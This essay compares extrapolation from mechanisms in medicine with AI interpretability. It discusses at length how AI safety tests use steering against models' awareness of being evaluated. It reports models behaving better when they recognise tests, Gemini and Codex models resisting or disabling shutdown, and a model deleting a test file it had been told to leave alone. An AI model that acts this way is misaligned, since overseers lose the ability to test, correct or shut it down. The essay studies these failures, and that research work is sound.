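Supporters of evidence-based medicine often turn to mechanisms when treating patients who would not have qualified for the trial. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes the drug benoxaprofen, which worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some older patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people often have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected the danger without another trial.

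The FDA lets a manufacturer sell a drug without knowing how it works, but its rules treat extrapolation beyond the trials differently. If too few people over 65 took part to show whether their response differs from younger people's, the label has to say so. The standard wording recommends caution about the dose, because older people more often have poor liver, kidney or heart function. And if a drug's mechanism is well understood and could harm a fetus, the manufacturer has to explain the risk on the label.

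The relevant mechanism may lie outside the body. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright compares two nutrition programmes for young children. In Tamil Nadu, in southern India, a package of food, health care and education for mothers cut severe malnutrition by at least a third among children aged six months to two years. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Food nourishes children in the same way in both places, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping and many mothers lived with a mother-in-law who ran the household. Much of the extra food went to other family members. Howick and colleagues add that knowing this might not have been enough, because giving the food directly to mothers could have made their relatives resentful and even abusive.

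Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, described a logical problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result from rats will hold in people, a researcher must know that the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But a researcher who already knew the mechanism in people would not seem to need the rats. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism at which the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, causes cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. All three species begin to break it down in a similar way, but at the next stage mice are very good at making it harmless, while rats and people are not. Rats are therefore the better guide to the danger for people.

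This comparison needed both the rats and the human samples. The rats provide evidence about cancer, which the human studies could not, because they looked at chemistry in blood samples and nobody can feed people aflatoxin to see how many get cancer. The human samples give a reason to think that the rat evidence is relevant to people. Howick and colleagues therefore go too far when they object that relying on studies of human samples made the rats redundant.

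### One trial and two theories

An invented example shows how much a false mechanism can matter. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients with an infection recover if they take a new drug, and 50 per cent recover without it. Half of the patients in the trial have livers that process drugs slowly.

According to theory A, the drug kills the bacteria and the liver turns it into something mildly poisonous. Recovery therefore rises by 30 points among people with slow livers and falls by 10 among everyone else. According to theory B, the drug does nothing useful until the liver converts it into the substance that kills the bacteria, and the unconverted drug is the poison. Recovery then falls by 10 points among people with slow livers and rises by 30 among the rest. If a fraction *s* of patients have slow livers, the average effects are

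$$\text{A: } 30s - 10(1-s) = 40s - 10 \qquad \text{B: } -10s + 30(1-s) = 30 - 40s$$

| Patients with slow livers | Effect according to A | Effect according to B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the trial) | +10 | +10 |
| 60% | +14 | +6 |
| 75% | +20 | 0 |
| 90% | +26 | −6 |

The trial's average result fits both theories perfectly. In a nursing home where 90 per cent of people have slow livers, though, one theory predicts a large benefit and the other predicts harm. Subtracting B from A gives the size of the disagreement:

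$$(40s - 10) - (30 - 40s) = 80\,(s - 0.5)$$

If B is true and doctors believe A, their error is zero when *s* is 0.5, as in the trial, and grows by 8 points for every 10 percentage points that *s* differs from 0.5. A false mechanism is therefore harmless when the treatment is used under the conditions in which it was tested. Otherwise, the error is proportional to how far conditions have changed and to how much the true and false theories disagree about the effect of that change (the source of the 80). If the nursing home differs from the trial only in ways that both theories treat alike, believing the wrong one causes no error.

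A wrong prediction doesn't always lead to a bad decision. If 60 per cent of patients have slow livers, doctors who wrongly believe A will expect too much of the drug, but they will still be right to prescribe it. They will start doing harm only when more than 75 per cent of patients have slow livers.

The error is strictly proportional here because the overall effect is an average over two kinds of patient. But an effect that depends on dose, stress or time may change much faster than the conditions do, as in metal fatigue.

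The doctors could have avoided the problem by recording how fast each patient's liver worked. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a formula for transferring results in such a case:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

*P* refers to the people in the trial and *P*\* to the new population, *do*(*x*) means giving everyone treatment *x*, *y* is the outcome, and *z* is the kind of patient. The formula weights the trial's result for each kind of patient by how common that kind is in the new population. The drug's effect is the difference between this weighted average with the drug and without it, and calculating it doesn't require knowing what the liver does to the drug. If B is true, the trial would show −10 for patients with slow livers and +30 for the rest, so the effect in the nursing home would be 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 30, or −6.

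The formula also helps with Steel's circle, because doctors only have to find out how many people in the nursing home have slow livers, not how the drug affects them. But they have to assume that the drug has the same effect on people with slow livers in the nursing home as in the trial, and the trial data alone can't justify that assumption.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the difficulty with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. In their example, people's response to the treatment depends on their age, but researchers in both cities recorded only language skills, which are related to age. New Yorkers have different skills on average, and the recorded data can fit two explanations. If New Yorkers are older, the treatment may affect them differently and the researchers may have to adjust for this. If they are the same age but learn these skills sooner, the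 treatment will have the same average effect in both cities, and adjusting for language skills would introduce an error.

Their method is to draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose causes might work differently in the two places. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether the result transfers. But the procedure assumes the diagram is correct. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both places, and a researcher who marks every variable to be safe can't transfer anything from the trial.

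### When the theory names the wrong conditions

People often use the false mechanism itself to judge whether the conditions of use match those of the test, which seriously weakens the rule that a false mechanism is harmless when they match. Suppose the doctors in the example believe a third theory, that the effect depends on body weight and not on the liver. They find that people in the nursing home weigh about the same as the trial patients, and conclude that they aren't extrapolating. They then give the drug to a group in which 90 per cent have slow livers. The Navy's lime juice passed the same kind of check because it was as sour as lemon juice.

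Conditions can also change because a treatment or a theory has been successful. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, a long trial finds that cholesterol predicts heart disease, so drug companies look for new ways to lower it. The old relationship may not hold for people taking the new drugs, even if they live in the city where the trial took place.

So the rule is true only if "matches" means that the conditions match in every respect that affects the result, whatever anyone believes about it. Someone who doesn't know which respects those are can still compare the conditions under each plausible theory and assume that the largest difference is the one that matters. They can also record any change of supplier, age group or storage time, even if it is unimportant under every theory. Recording such changes would have caught the switch from lemons to limes, but it can also produce a great many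 false alarms, since no two hospitals are alike.

A better protection is to keep measuring the outcome. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment gradually and changing it in response to what happens. They also discuss pragmatic trials, which exclude as few people as possible and copy the conditions of ordinary use, so their results need less extrapolation. Neither approach requires knowing the mechanism. But a trial can't copy conditions that don't exist yet, and gradual introduction works well only if failures appear quickly and people can recognise them. The deaths caused by the arrhythmia drugs were hard to recognise because they looked like deaths from ordinary heart disease.

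When an outcome is slow to appear or hard to see, a theory about the mechanism is often the only guide to where the danger might be. Such theories have a poor record, so it makes sense to trust them more as reasons to stop than as reasons to go ahead. A mistaken warning about old people's livers might deprive some patients of a useful drug, but a mistaken reassurance could kill them. This is only a rough preference, because going without a drug can also kill people.

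### The same dispute about language models

AI researchers disagree along similar lines about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The field's most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had stopped pursuing this goal. It now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for what researchers want to achieve with future ones.

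Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly trying to make the rebuilt activations closer to the originals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls learning little in the first half of that year, because it was unclear what a smaller error was good for. The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a probe built from a few understandable features would handle unfamiliar kinds of data better than an ordinary probe, and this turned out to be largely false. Sparse autoencoders were good for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, but simpler probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew what they wanted to detect or change.

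The Google DeepMind team's favourite example is about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers at Anthropic compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it took the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The team concludes that a very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough for useful work.

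But interpreting the 8 per cent depends on a claim about the mechanism. The team acknowledges in a footnote that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened but call it an important possibility to check. The explanation matters because Anthropic wanted to know how the unedited model would behave with real users, which means extrapolating from an edited model in a test. It would not have mattered if the only aim had been to change the model's test score.

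A proxy task is a surrogate outcome for research, and it can mislead as counting extra heartbeats did. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a badly designed test and still miss every strategic lie. To guard against this, the team keeps looking for ways a detector could do well on the task but fail at the real goal, which usually requires some idea of how the detector works.

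Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can produce a full mechanistic account of a large model. The model's parameters take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to leave out the unusual cases where simple rules fail, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against trying to explain everything a model does, but a weaker one against trying to answer one question, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

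Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying and editing broad patterns of activity instead of individual components, and argue that safety research can progress without knowing the mechanism. They may be right, but edits to broad patterns can also work for reasons other than the proposed one. When Shih and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards the past tense, a vector for an unrelated task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense.

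Other critics think Google DeepMind has given up too much. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, calls the approach "quietly broken". A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, and that a field which asks for quick results may never make discoveries like them. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points to practical benefits from the field so far, such as better designs for some neural networks. That is evidence that studying mechanisms can be useful, though it doesn't show that the explanations were complete or even true.

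The strongest reason to want to know the true mechanism is that future models will differ from the ones researchers have tested. Google DeepMind expects them to be "qualitatively different" in many ways, though it also thinks the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble today's language models. By the rule from the drug example, a company may not need to know why an edit worked if it edited a model it already runs and can see within a day whether the fault is gone. A company that uses this year's tests as a reason to trust next year's model is extrapolating much further, in ways it may not know how to measure.

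Even if we know why an intervention works on this year's model, it may fail on the next one, which may work differently. Google DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning, concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and told it that shutdown took priority over everything else. After that it always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instructions. So even if confusion explains Gemini's behavior, it may not fully explain that of the Codex models.

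This is the extrapolator's circle again, and Steel's partial solution applies. Researchers who know how a safeguard works in one model can check the stages most likely to have changed in the next, without waiting for a failure. For example, they can test whether the later layers still respond to the same direction. But if their explanation of the first model is false, they may check the wrong stages, find them unchanged, and trust the safeguard more than they would have with no explanation.

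## Which tests expose a false mechanism before it fails in use?

The table below compares the earlier cases. The last column gives a test that somebody could have run at the time.

| Case | What changed | How long the failure stayed hidden | Who noticed | Test available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning Havana | The disease: yellow fever instead of malaria | About two years | Army health officers | Compare deaths in clean and dirty districts |
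| Lime juice | Limes replaced lemons around 1860 | 15 years; the cause, nearly 60 | Arctic crews, then researchers in 1918 | Give scurvy patients the stored juice and no fresh food |
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Nothing | Years, until April 1989 | The board overseeing a trial | Count deaths against a placebo |
| Iniparib | Nothing | Until a larger trial failed | The trial's researchers, and chemists | Measure PARP activity in tumours |
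| Ten cancer drugs | Nothing | Until 2019 | An outside laboratory | Delete the target's gene with CRISPR, then add the drug |
| Copper protectors | The aim: clean hulls as well as sound copper | Months | Davy | Leave protected boats in harbour, as Davy did |
| Duralumin | Years of sea air, sometimes after a hot-water quench | Years | Users, then metallurgists | Soak strips in salt water, then stretch them until they break |
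| The Comet | Airliners had not had the test cabin's overload | 20 months of service | Investigators, after two crashes | Fatigue-test a cabin with an airliner's history |
| High-alumina cement | Age, warmth and damp | Until 1973 in Britain | Investigators, after roofs fell | Keep samples warm and wet before crushing them |
| Batch normalisation | Smaller batches | Up to three years | Other researchers | Train with two images per batch |
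| Rewards for correct answers | Models from other developers | Months | Shao and colleagues | Give rewards at random |
| Defences against altered images | Attacks adapted to each defence | Months | Outside researchers | Let the search change the image without limit |

In nine of the twelve rows, something changed between the test and the use. In the other three, all about drugs, nothing changed, but nobody had yet tested what mattered, which was whether patients lived or what the drug did inside a tumour cell. Failures were found fastest when someone looked for them and slowest when they took years to develop.

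Twelve cases can't support much more than that. Somebody eventually discovered all of these failures, so they are weak evidence of how long other failures stay hidden. The last column also relies on hindsight. De Havilland would have had to choose the right fatigue test from many before anyone knew why the cabins broke. Knowing which kinds of test expose many different false explanations is therefore more useful.

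### Tests that separate explanations

A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. If *M* is the proposed mechanism, *R* is a rival and *r* is the result, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M\mid r)}{P(R\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid M)}{P(r\mid R)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}$$

The bad-air and mosquito theories of fever both predict fewer cases around a drained marsh, with about equal probability, so counting cases barely changes the odds between them. A result that has a 90 per cent chance under the proposed mechanism and a 10 per cent chance under its rival multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by nine.

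One way to get such a result is to remove the supposed target, as Sheltzer's group did with the ten cancer drugs. The intervention should then stop working if the explanation is true and keep working if it is false. The test can mislead if the cell dies without the protein, as with CDK11, or if another part takes over the missing part's job. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites experiments in which other parts of a neural network took over in this way. Removing a part may therefore have no effect even if the intact model uses it.

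Another test is to supply the supposed ingredient alone. If acid cures scurvy, vinegar should cure it too, but in Lind's trial it didn't. Trotter tried a version of this test with his citric acid crystals and got the wrong answer. He needed a second group of sailors, eating the same food without the crystals, to see whether the crystals made any difference. Random rewards served as this kind of matched control for Shao and colleagues.

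Varying the dose can also help. Weeds grew on the hull with Davy's larger iron bands, while with the smallest the copper dissolved slightly and stayed clean. These results suggested that the dissolving copper kept the hull clean. Another useful test is whether an ingredient works in the amounts that occur naturally. The steering vectors that Shih and colleagues tested did not work in those amounts.

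Someone who knows the true mechanism should be able to predict where the intervention will fail. A new population is therefore most informative when the competing explanations predict different results for it. If random rewards help Qwen by strengthening its habit of writing code, they should do little for a model that gains nothing from writing code, and they mostly did little for Llama. Testing several more Qwen models would have been easier but much less informative.

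Looking for effects that the explanation rules out can take even less work, because the data may already exist. Two examples are the yellow fever in Havana's cleanest districts and the finding that women taking oestrogen were less likely to be murdered. This test needs no rival theory, but people can ignore the result, as many Londoners did when the foul-smelling summer of 1858 brought no epidemic.

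### When a random direction is not enough

All these tests are easier to run on neural networks, because a researcher can rerun a network with one change as often as she likes. The usual matched control for a steering vector is a random direction of the same length. If the random direction changes the model's behaviour just as much, the content of the vector didn't matter. But *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes a result that would have passed this control and failed a better one.

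The experiment gave language models multiple-choice questions and a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In the three main models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. They might have been using their internal record of the hint without mentioning it, or making up a reason to fit the answer.

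Eftekharizadeh trained a direction to read from the model's activations which option a hint had named. Eftekharizadeh then erased that direction and measured how far the model's predictions for the first word of its explanation moved towards those it would make with a different hint. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction identified the hint very accurately, and erasing it had more effect than erasing a random direction typical of the model's activations. But a direction trained the same way on scrambled hint labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of the effect seems to have come from the procedure. The effect was also only about 0.3 per cent as large as that of actually changing the hint.

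Directions of equal length can still make edits of different sizes. If the activations are (3, 1), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes 3 and erasing (0, 1) removes 1. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, was the only one to pass, on a test that replaced the hint's value instead of erasing it. In that test, the real direction's edits were about three times as large as the scrambled direction's and twelve times as large as the random one's, so the size of the edits could explain the result.

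The September 2026 paper proposes a general standard for claims about whether a model's explanations draw on what caused its answers. An effect counts as specific only if its confidence interval excludes zero, the control reproduces clearly less than half of it, and the control's own effect is close to zero. A claim that fails is "not established" rather than false, because the model may use the hint in a way nobody tested. The fourth model shows that passing doesn't prove a claim either.

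Edits made through a sparse autoencoder need a further control, because the autoencoder does not rebuild the activations exactly. Write *e* = *h* − (*b* + *Dz*) for the part it misses. A researcher who changes the features from *z* to *z*′ and inserts the rebuilt activations also deletes *e*, and the model may be reacting to that. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that keeps the error:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

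Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder rebuilds it as 9, and editing a feature lowers the rebuilt value to 7. Inserting 7 changes the activation by 3, although the feature accounts for only 2 of that. The other 1 is reconstruction error, and adding it back gives 8. Even with this correction, the model might never produce the edited activation by itself.

### Networks that have learned nothing

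In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends doing the same kind of check in AI by running the whole analysis on a network that cannot contain the mechanism.

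*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes earlier tests of this kind in image recognition. In 2018, researchers tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relies on. They scrambled the classifier's weights, or trained it on random labels, to see whether the highlighted parts changed. Only two of the methods fully passed.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the check on sparse autoencoders. They took the Pythia open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They trained autoencoders on both. A separate language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which words in new text activated the feature.

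In the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones, so features can be easy to describe without having been learned. Scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced every input word with fresh noise, so overly generous scoring alone doesn't explain the result.

One suggested explanation is that text already has a structure that a random network passes along. Even an untrained network can have a feature that responds only to the word "river", and such a feature is easy to describe. Features in the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words. So training made a difference that the usual score didn't reflect. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of learned features, but the control can't show that any particular feature is an artefact.

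Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. They either fixed some of the autoencoder's parts at random values or let its directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 in a test of targeted edits, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. However, the limit on movement was looser than it sounds, because up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could still be new.

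Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing because they made the 3,200 true features themselves. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best found 43 per cent.

Checking that an explanation fits the trained network better than a random one is a weak test. It rules out explanations that would fit almost any network, but several incompatible explanations may still fit the trained network.

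### Does the model normally use that route?

A patch can succeed through a route that the model never uses in normal operation. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), common interventions often push activations outside their natural range, where such routes may become active. One check is to measure how far the edited activations are from ordinary ones.

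Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that check by hiding routes of their own in four language models. Each hidden unit computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u\cdot x - b)$$

where *x* is the input to a later layer, *u* is a direction, and *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u*·*x* on any of the test prompts. If that largest value is 4 and *b* is 4.2, the unit stays at 0 on every prompt and the model behaves as before. An edit that pushes *u*·*x* to 5 switches it on. Liu and Chen could then turn the hidden units off and repeat any successful edit. If the answer changed back, the edit had depended on the hidden route.

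An edit's distance from ordinary activations was a poor guide to whether it used a hidden route. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than guessing in all four models, because edits that used a hidden route tended to stay closer to ordinary activations.

A check further along in the model did better. Liu and Chen restricted every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This was good at catching routes that pushed individual neurons out of range. No version of the check reliably caught routes where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, though a refined version caught more of them in some models.

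In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on neurons being out of range. In an unmodified Qwen model the figure was about 30 per cent on a grammar task, but those edits were designed to avoid the direction known to carry the answer. Ordinary edits may therefore use such routes only rarely, although the low figures exclude any routes the check can't detect.

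Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to make predictions. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes a system that finds odd behaviour in language models, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour changes over 30 responses. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the results. Its predictions were no better when it had tools for reading the other model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, than when it had only the transcript. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and were caused by something in the prompt. The tools may be more useful for behaviour that can't be investigated by editing a prompt, but this experiment gives no evidence of that.

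### Proposals for reporting the evidence

In May 2026, Lin and Liu proposed in *Position* that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the method that supports the claim. The paper would then list the assumptions, test each one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. One assumption of activation patching is that the patch does not activate a dormant route.

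They read ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly and four not at all. Eight treated a good score on some measure, wholly or partly, as if it established the cause. They chose the papers themselves and only one person classified them, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field. A follow-up with two readers also found no such section in thirty papers, but the readers saw only abstracts and basic details, which could hardly have revealed one. Disclosure would help readers know what to check, but it can't cover assumptions that a paper's writers haven't noticed.

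Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with the problem of chance. If a researcher runs *n* intervention tests, each with a score between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. With 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, that is about 0.03. But the formula holds only if she fixes *n* in advance. If she keeps looking at the results and stops when they seem good, she needs a different interval. The July 2026 paper provides intervals that stay valid however often she looks. The simplest is 0.07 either way after 2,000 tests, and one that adapts to how much the scores vary is only about 0.005. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, 102 tests were enough to certify that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90 per cent of the behaviour.

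The guarantee covers only the interventions the researcher chose to sample. In one of Asiaee's examples, a simplified image network agreed with the original 99 per cent of the time when each unit had a one in ten chance of being swapped, but only 69 per cent when the chance was one in two. The method also does not show whether the proposed mechanism is the real one, as the paper acknowledges. A patch that worked through a route the network does not normally use could produce just as narrow an interval.

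In their October 2026 survey of 138 studies of sparse autoencoders, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by the claim it is meant to support. For a claim about a mechanism, a change in behaviour without proper controls is weak evidence, and a targeted edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires varying the meaning of the input, correcting for reconstruction error and testing alternative routes. For a claim that a feature is useful for controlling a model, they ask instead for comparisons with other methods and measurements of side effects. The same steering experiment can therefore be strong evidence of control and weak evidence about the mechanism. The grades reflect which tests a study ran, so a study with the top grade could still miss a hidden route like those that Liu and Chen's check missed.

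### What monitoring adds

Monitoring an intervention in use can reveal failures even if nobody has thought of the right rival explanation. It also covers many more uses than testing can. If an intervention fails once in 10,000 uses, 3,000 tests have a 74 per cent chance of showing no failures, while 30,000 uses have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure.

Someone still has to notice the failure. The makers of the heart-rhythm drugs missed the extra deaths because they had no similar untreated patients for comparison. A company that steers a language model could, if it is safe, leave the steering off in a small random share of conversations and compare the results. Asiaee's intervals would suit such a trial because the company would check the results constantly.

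If the first failure could be a disaster, as it was with the Comet, people need to watch for earlier signs. Inspectors can look for small cracks, and the owner of a concrete building can crush a spare beam every few years. A company can check whether a model's activations in use still resemble those in its tests. But what people choose to watch usually depends on how they expect the failure to happen. An inspector who expected duralumin to corrode like iron would have checked only its surface.

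## Where do AI safety assessments rely on interventions in a model's internals?

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, similar to safety cases, in which it argues that a model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Much of the evidence comes from putting the model into invented situations to see whether it lies, helps a criminal or resists being shut down.

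These tests can mislead if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company calls this the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. One of its responses is steering. Researchers find a direction associated with evaluation awareness and subtract it from the activations while the model takes the tests. The reasoning has three steps:

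1. The direction carries the model's belief that it is in a test.
2. Subtracting the direction removes the belief.
3. Without the belief, the model behaves as it would in real use.

"Belief" here means whatever internal state makes the model treat a situation as a test. The experiment directly supports the effect claim that subtracting the vector changes how often the model misbehaves in those tests. Steps 1 and 2 are mechanism claims, and step 3 is an extrapolation.

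### Results from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5.2

In a 2025 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time when Anthropic steered it. Anthropic steered later models in the same general way, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method.

An automated process generated pairs of prompts that differed in only one idea. In one set, the difference was whether an agent recognised that it was being tested. In another, it was whether someone reviewed the model's outputs. The last set was about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. The researchers made each steering vector from the difference in average activations between the two kinds of prompt.

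They rescaled the vectors so that a strength of 1 corresponded to the average length of the activations in the middle layer, then subtracted them at every layer. They set the strength to 0.1, roughly the largest value at which the model still wrote normally. As controls, they subtracted vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving.

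Subtracting the awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention tests less often. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most. The subtraction had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Within these categories, the control vectors and some of the awareness vectors had smaller or non-significant effects. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic cautions that it used an early version of the model and a slightly different set of scenarios from its main audit.

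To estimate how often the model recognised a test, Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into a short description in words. After researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside Anthropic, seven (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed such awareness. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes, because these would look more like its audits.

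Later models seem to recognise tests more readily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's activations appear to largely separate tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic introduced a score from 1 to 10 for each audit transcript. An investigator examines the model's internals, and a judge gives a 6 or more if awareness of being tested seems to have shaped something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts.

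*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that readers can learn little from that score about how the awareness affected the model's behavior. The model may have behaved better, worse or just differently, and by any amount. The score also implies a causal claim based on reading activations, but only changing the activations could test that claim.

| Model | Signs of evaluation awareness | Reported effect on behaviour |
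|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Much better at recognising tests than earlier models | Misbehaviour rose from none to about 8% under steering |
| Opus 4.6 | Reasoned openly about tests about as often as Opus 4.5 | Moderate, mainly on cooperation with misuse |
| Mythos Preview | 7.6% of audit turns | Moderate rise under steering, mainly in cooperation with misuse |
| Sonnet 5 | Activations largely separate tests from real use | Modest |
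| Mythos 5.2 | 43% of audit transcripts (Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32%) | Little or no estimate, according to cheema |

The percentages in the last row are comparable with one another but not with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, because a transcript contains many turns. Using a different measure, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

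### Does the direction carry the belief?

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe from the difference between average activations on prompts that announced a test and prompts that described the same situation without saying it was a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. If both tools had measured the same belief well, they should have agreed more. Anthropic put more trust in transcripts that both tools flagged, which is sensible when judging a single conversation. This helps less with the steering experiment, whose vectors were built in much the same way as the probe.

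Two tools also gave conflicting results on a training episode in which the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about one word in ten, but the researchers found no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader. They trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. They may be right, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether the supposed awareness affected what the model did.

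A direction that separates test prompts from ordinary ones can fail when the wording changes, as an independent researcher found in a preliminary experiment in 2026. The researcher gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same questions with wording that suggested either a test or real use, and used the difference in average activations as the direction. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. In layer 24, the direction scored about 0.99 on the kinds of wording used to build it, but only 0.64 on new wording, which was no better than the controls. In layer 12, it scored 0.90 on new wording. The layer-24 direction had apparently picked up particular phrases, yet anyone choosing a layer by its score on familiar wording would have chosen layer 24.

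In Anthropic's experiments, the direction might instead represent something close to the belief that the model is being tested, such as suspicion. In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace and refused when a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The verbaliser's description was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". A manipulative user is a reason to refuse whether or not the conversation is a test. If the vector represented general wariness of users, subtracting it would make the model more willing to help with misuse, where the largest effect appeared. Control vectors about trains could not rule this out. A better control would be a vector that represents distrust of a user but nothing about tests.

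If step 1 is false, a rise in misbehaviour under steering is a side effect of the vector, and the company may worry about the wrong thing. Misreading a small effect is more dangerous. Mythos Preview's deception and power-seeking changed little under steering, which might mean that its good behaviour there does not depend on recognising a test, but subtracting a vector unrelated to the belief would probably also change little. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers need to try the procedure on a model already known to behave differently in tests and see whether steering exposes the difference.

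### Does subtracting the direction remove the belief?

Tim Hua and colleagues trained such a model for a paper presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When writing Python code, the model added type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds, in tests but not in ordinary use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. Steering then made it write code as it did in ordinary use, even with the cue present. They had made the steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, so the vector is unlikely to have worked by carrying information about type hints.

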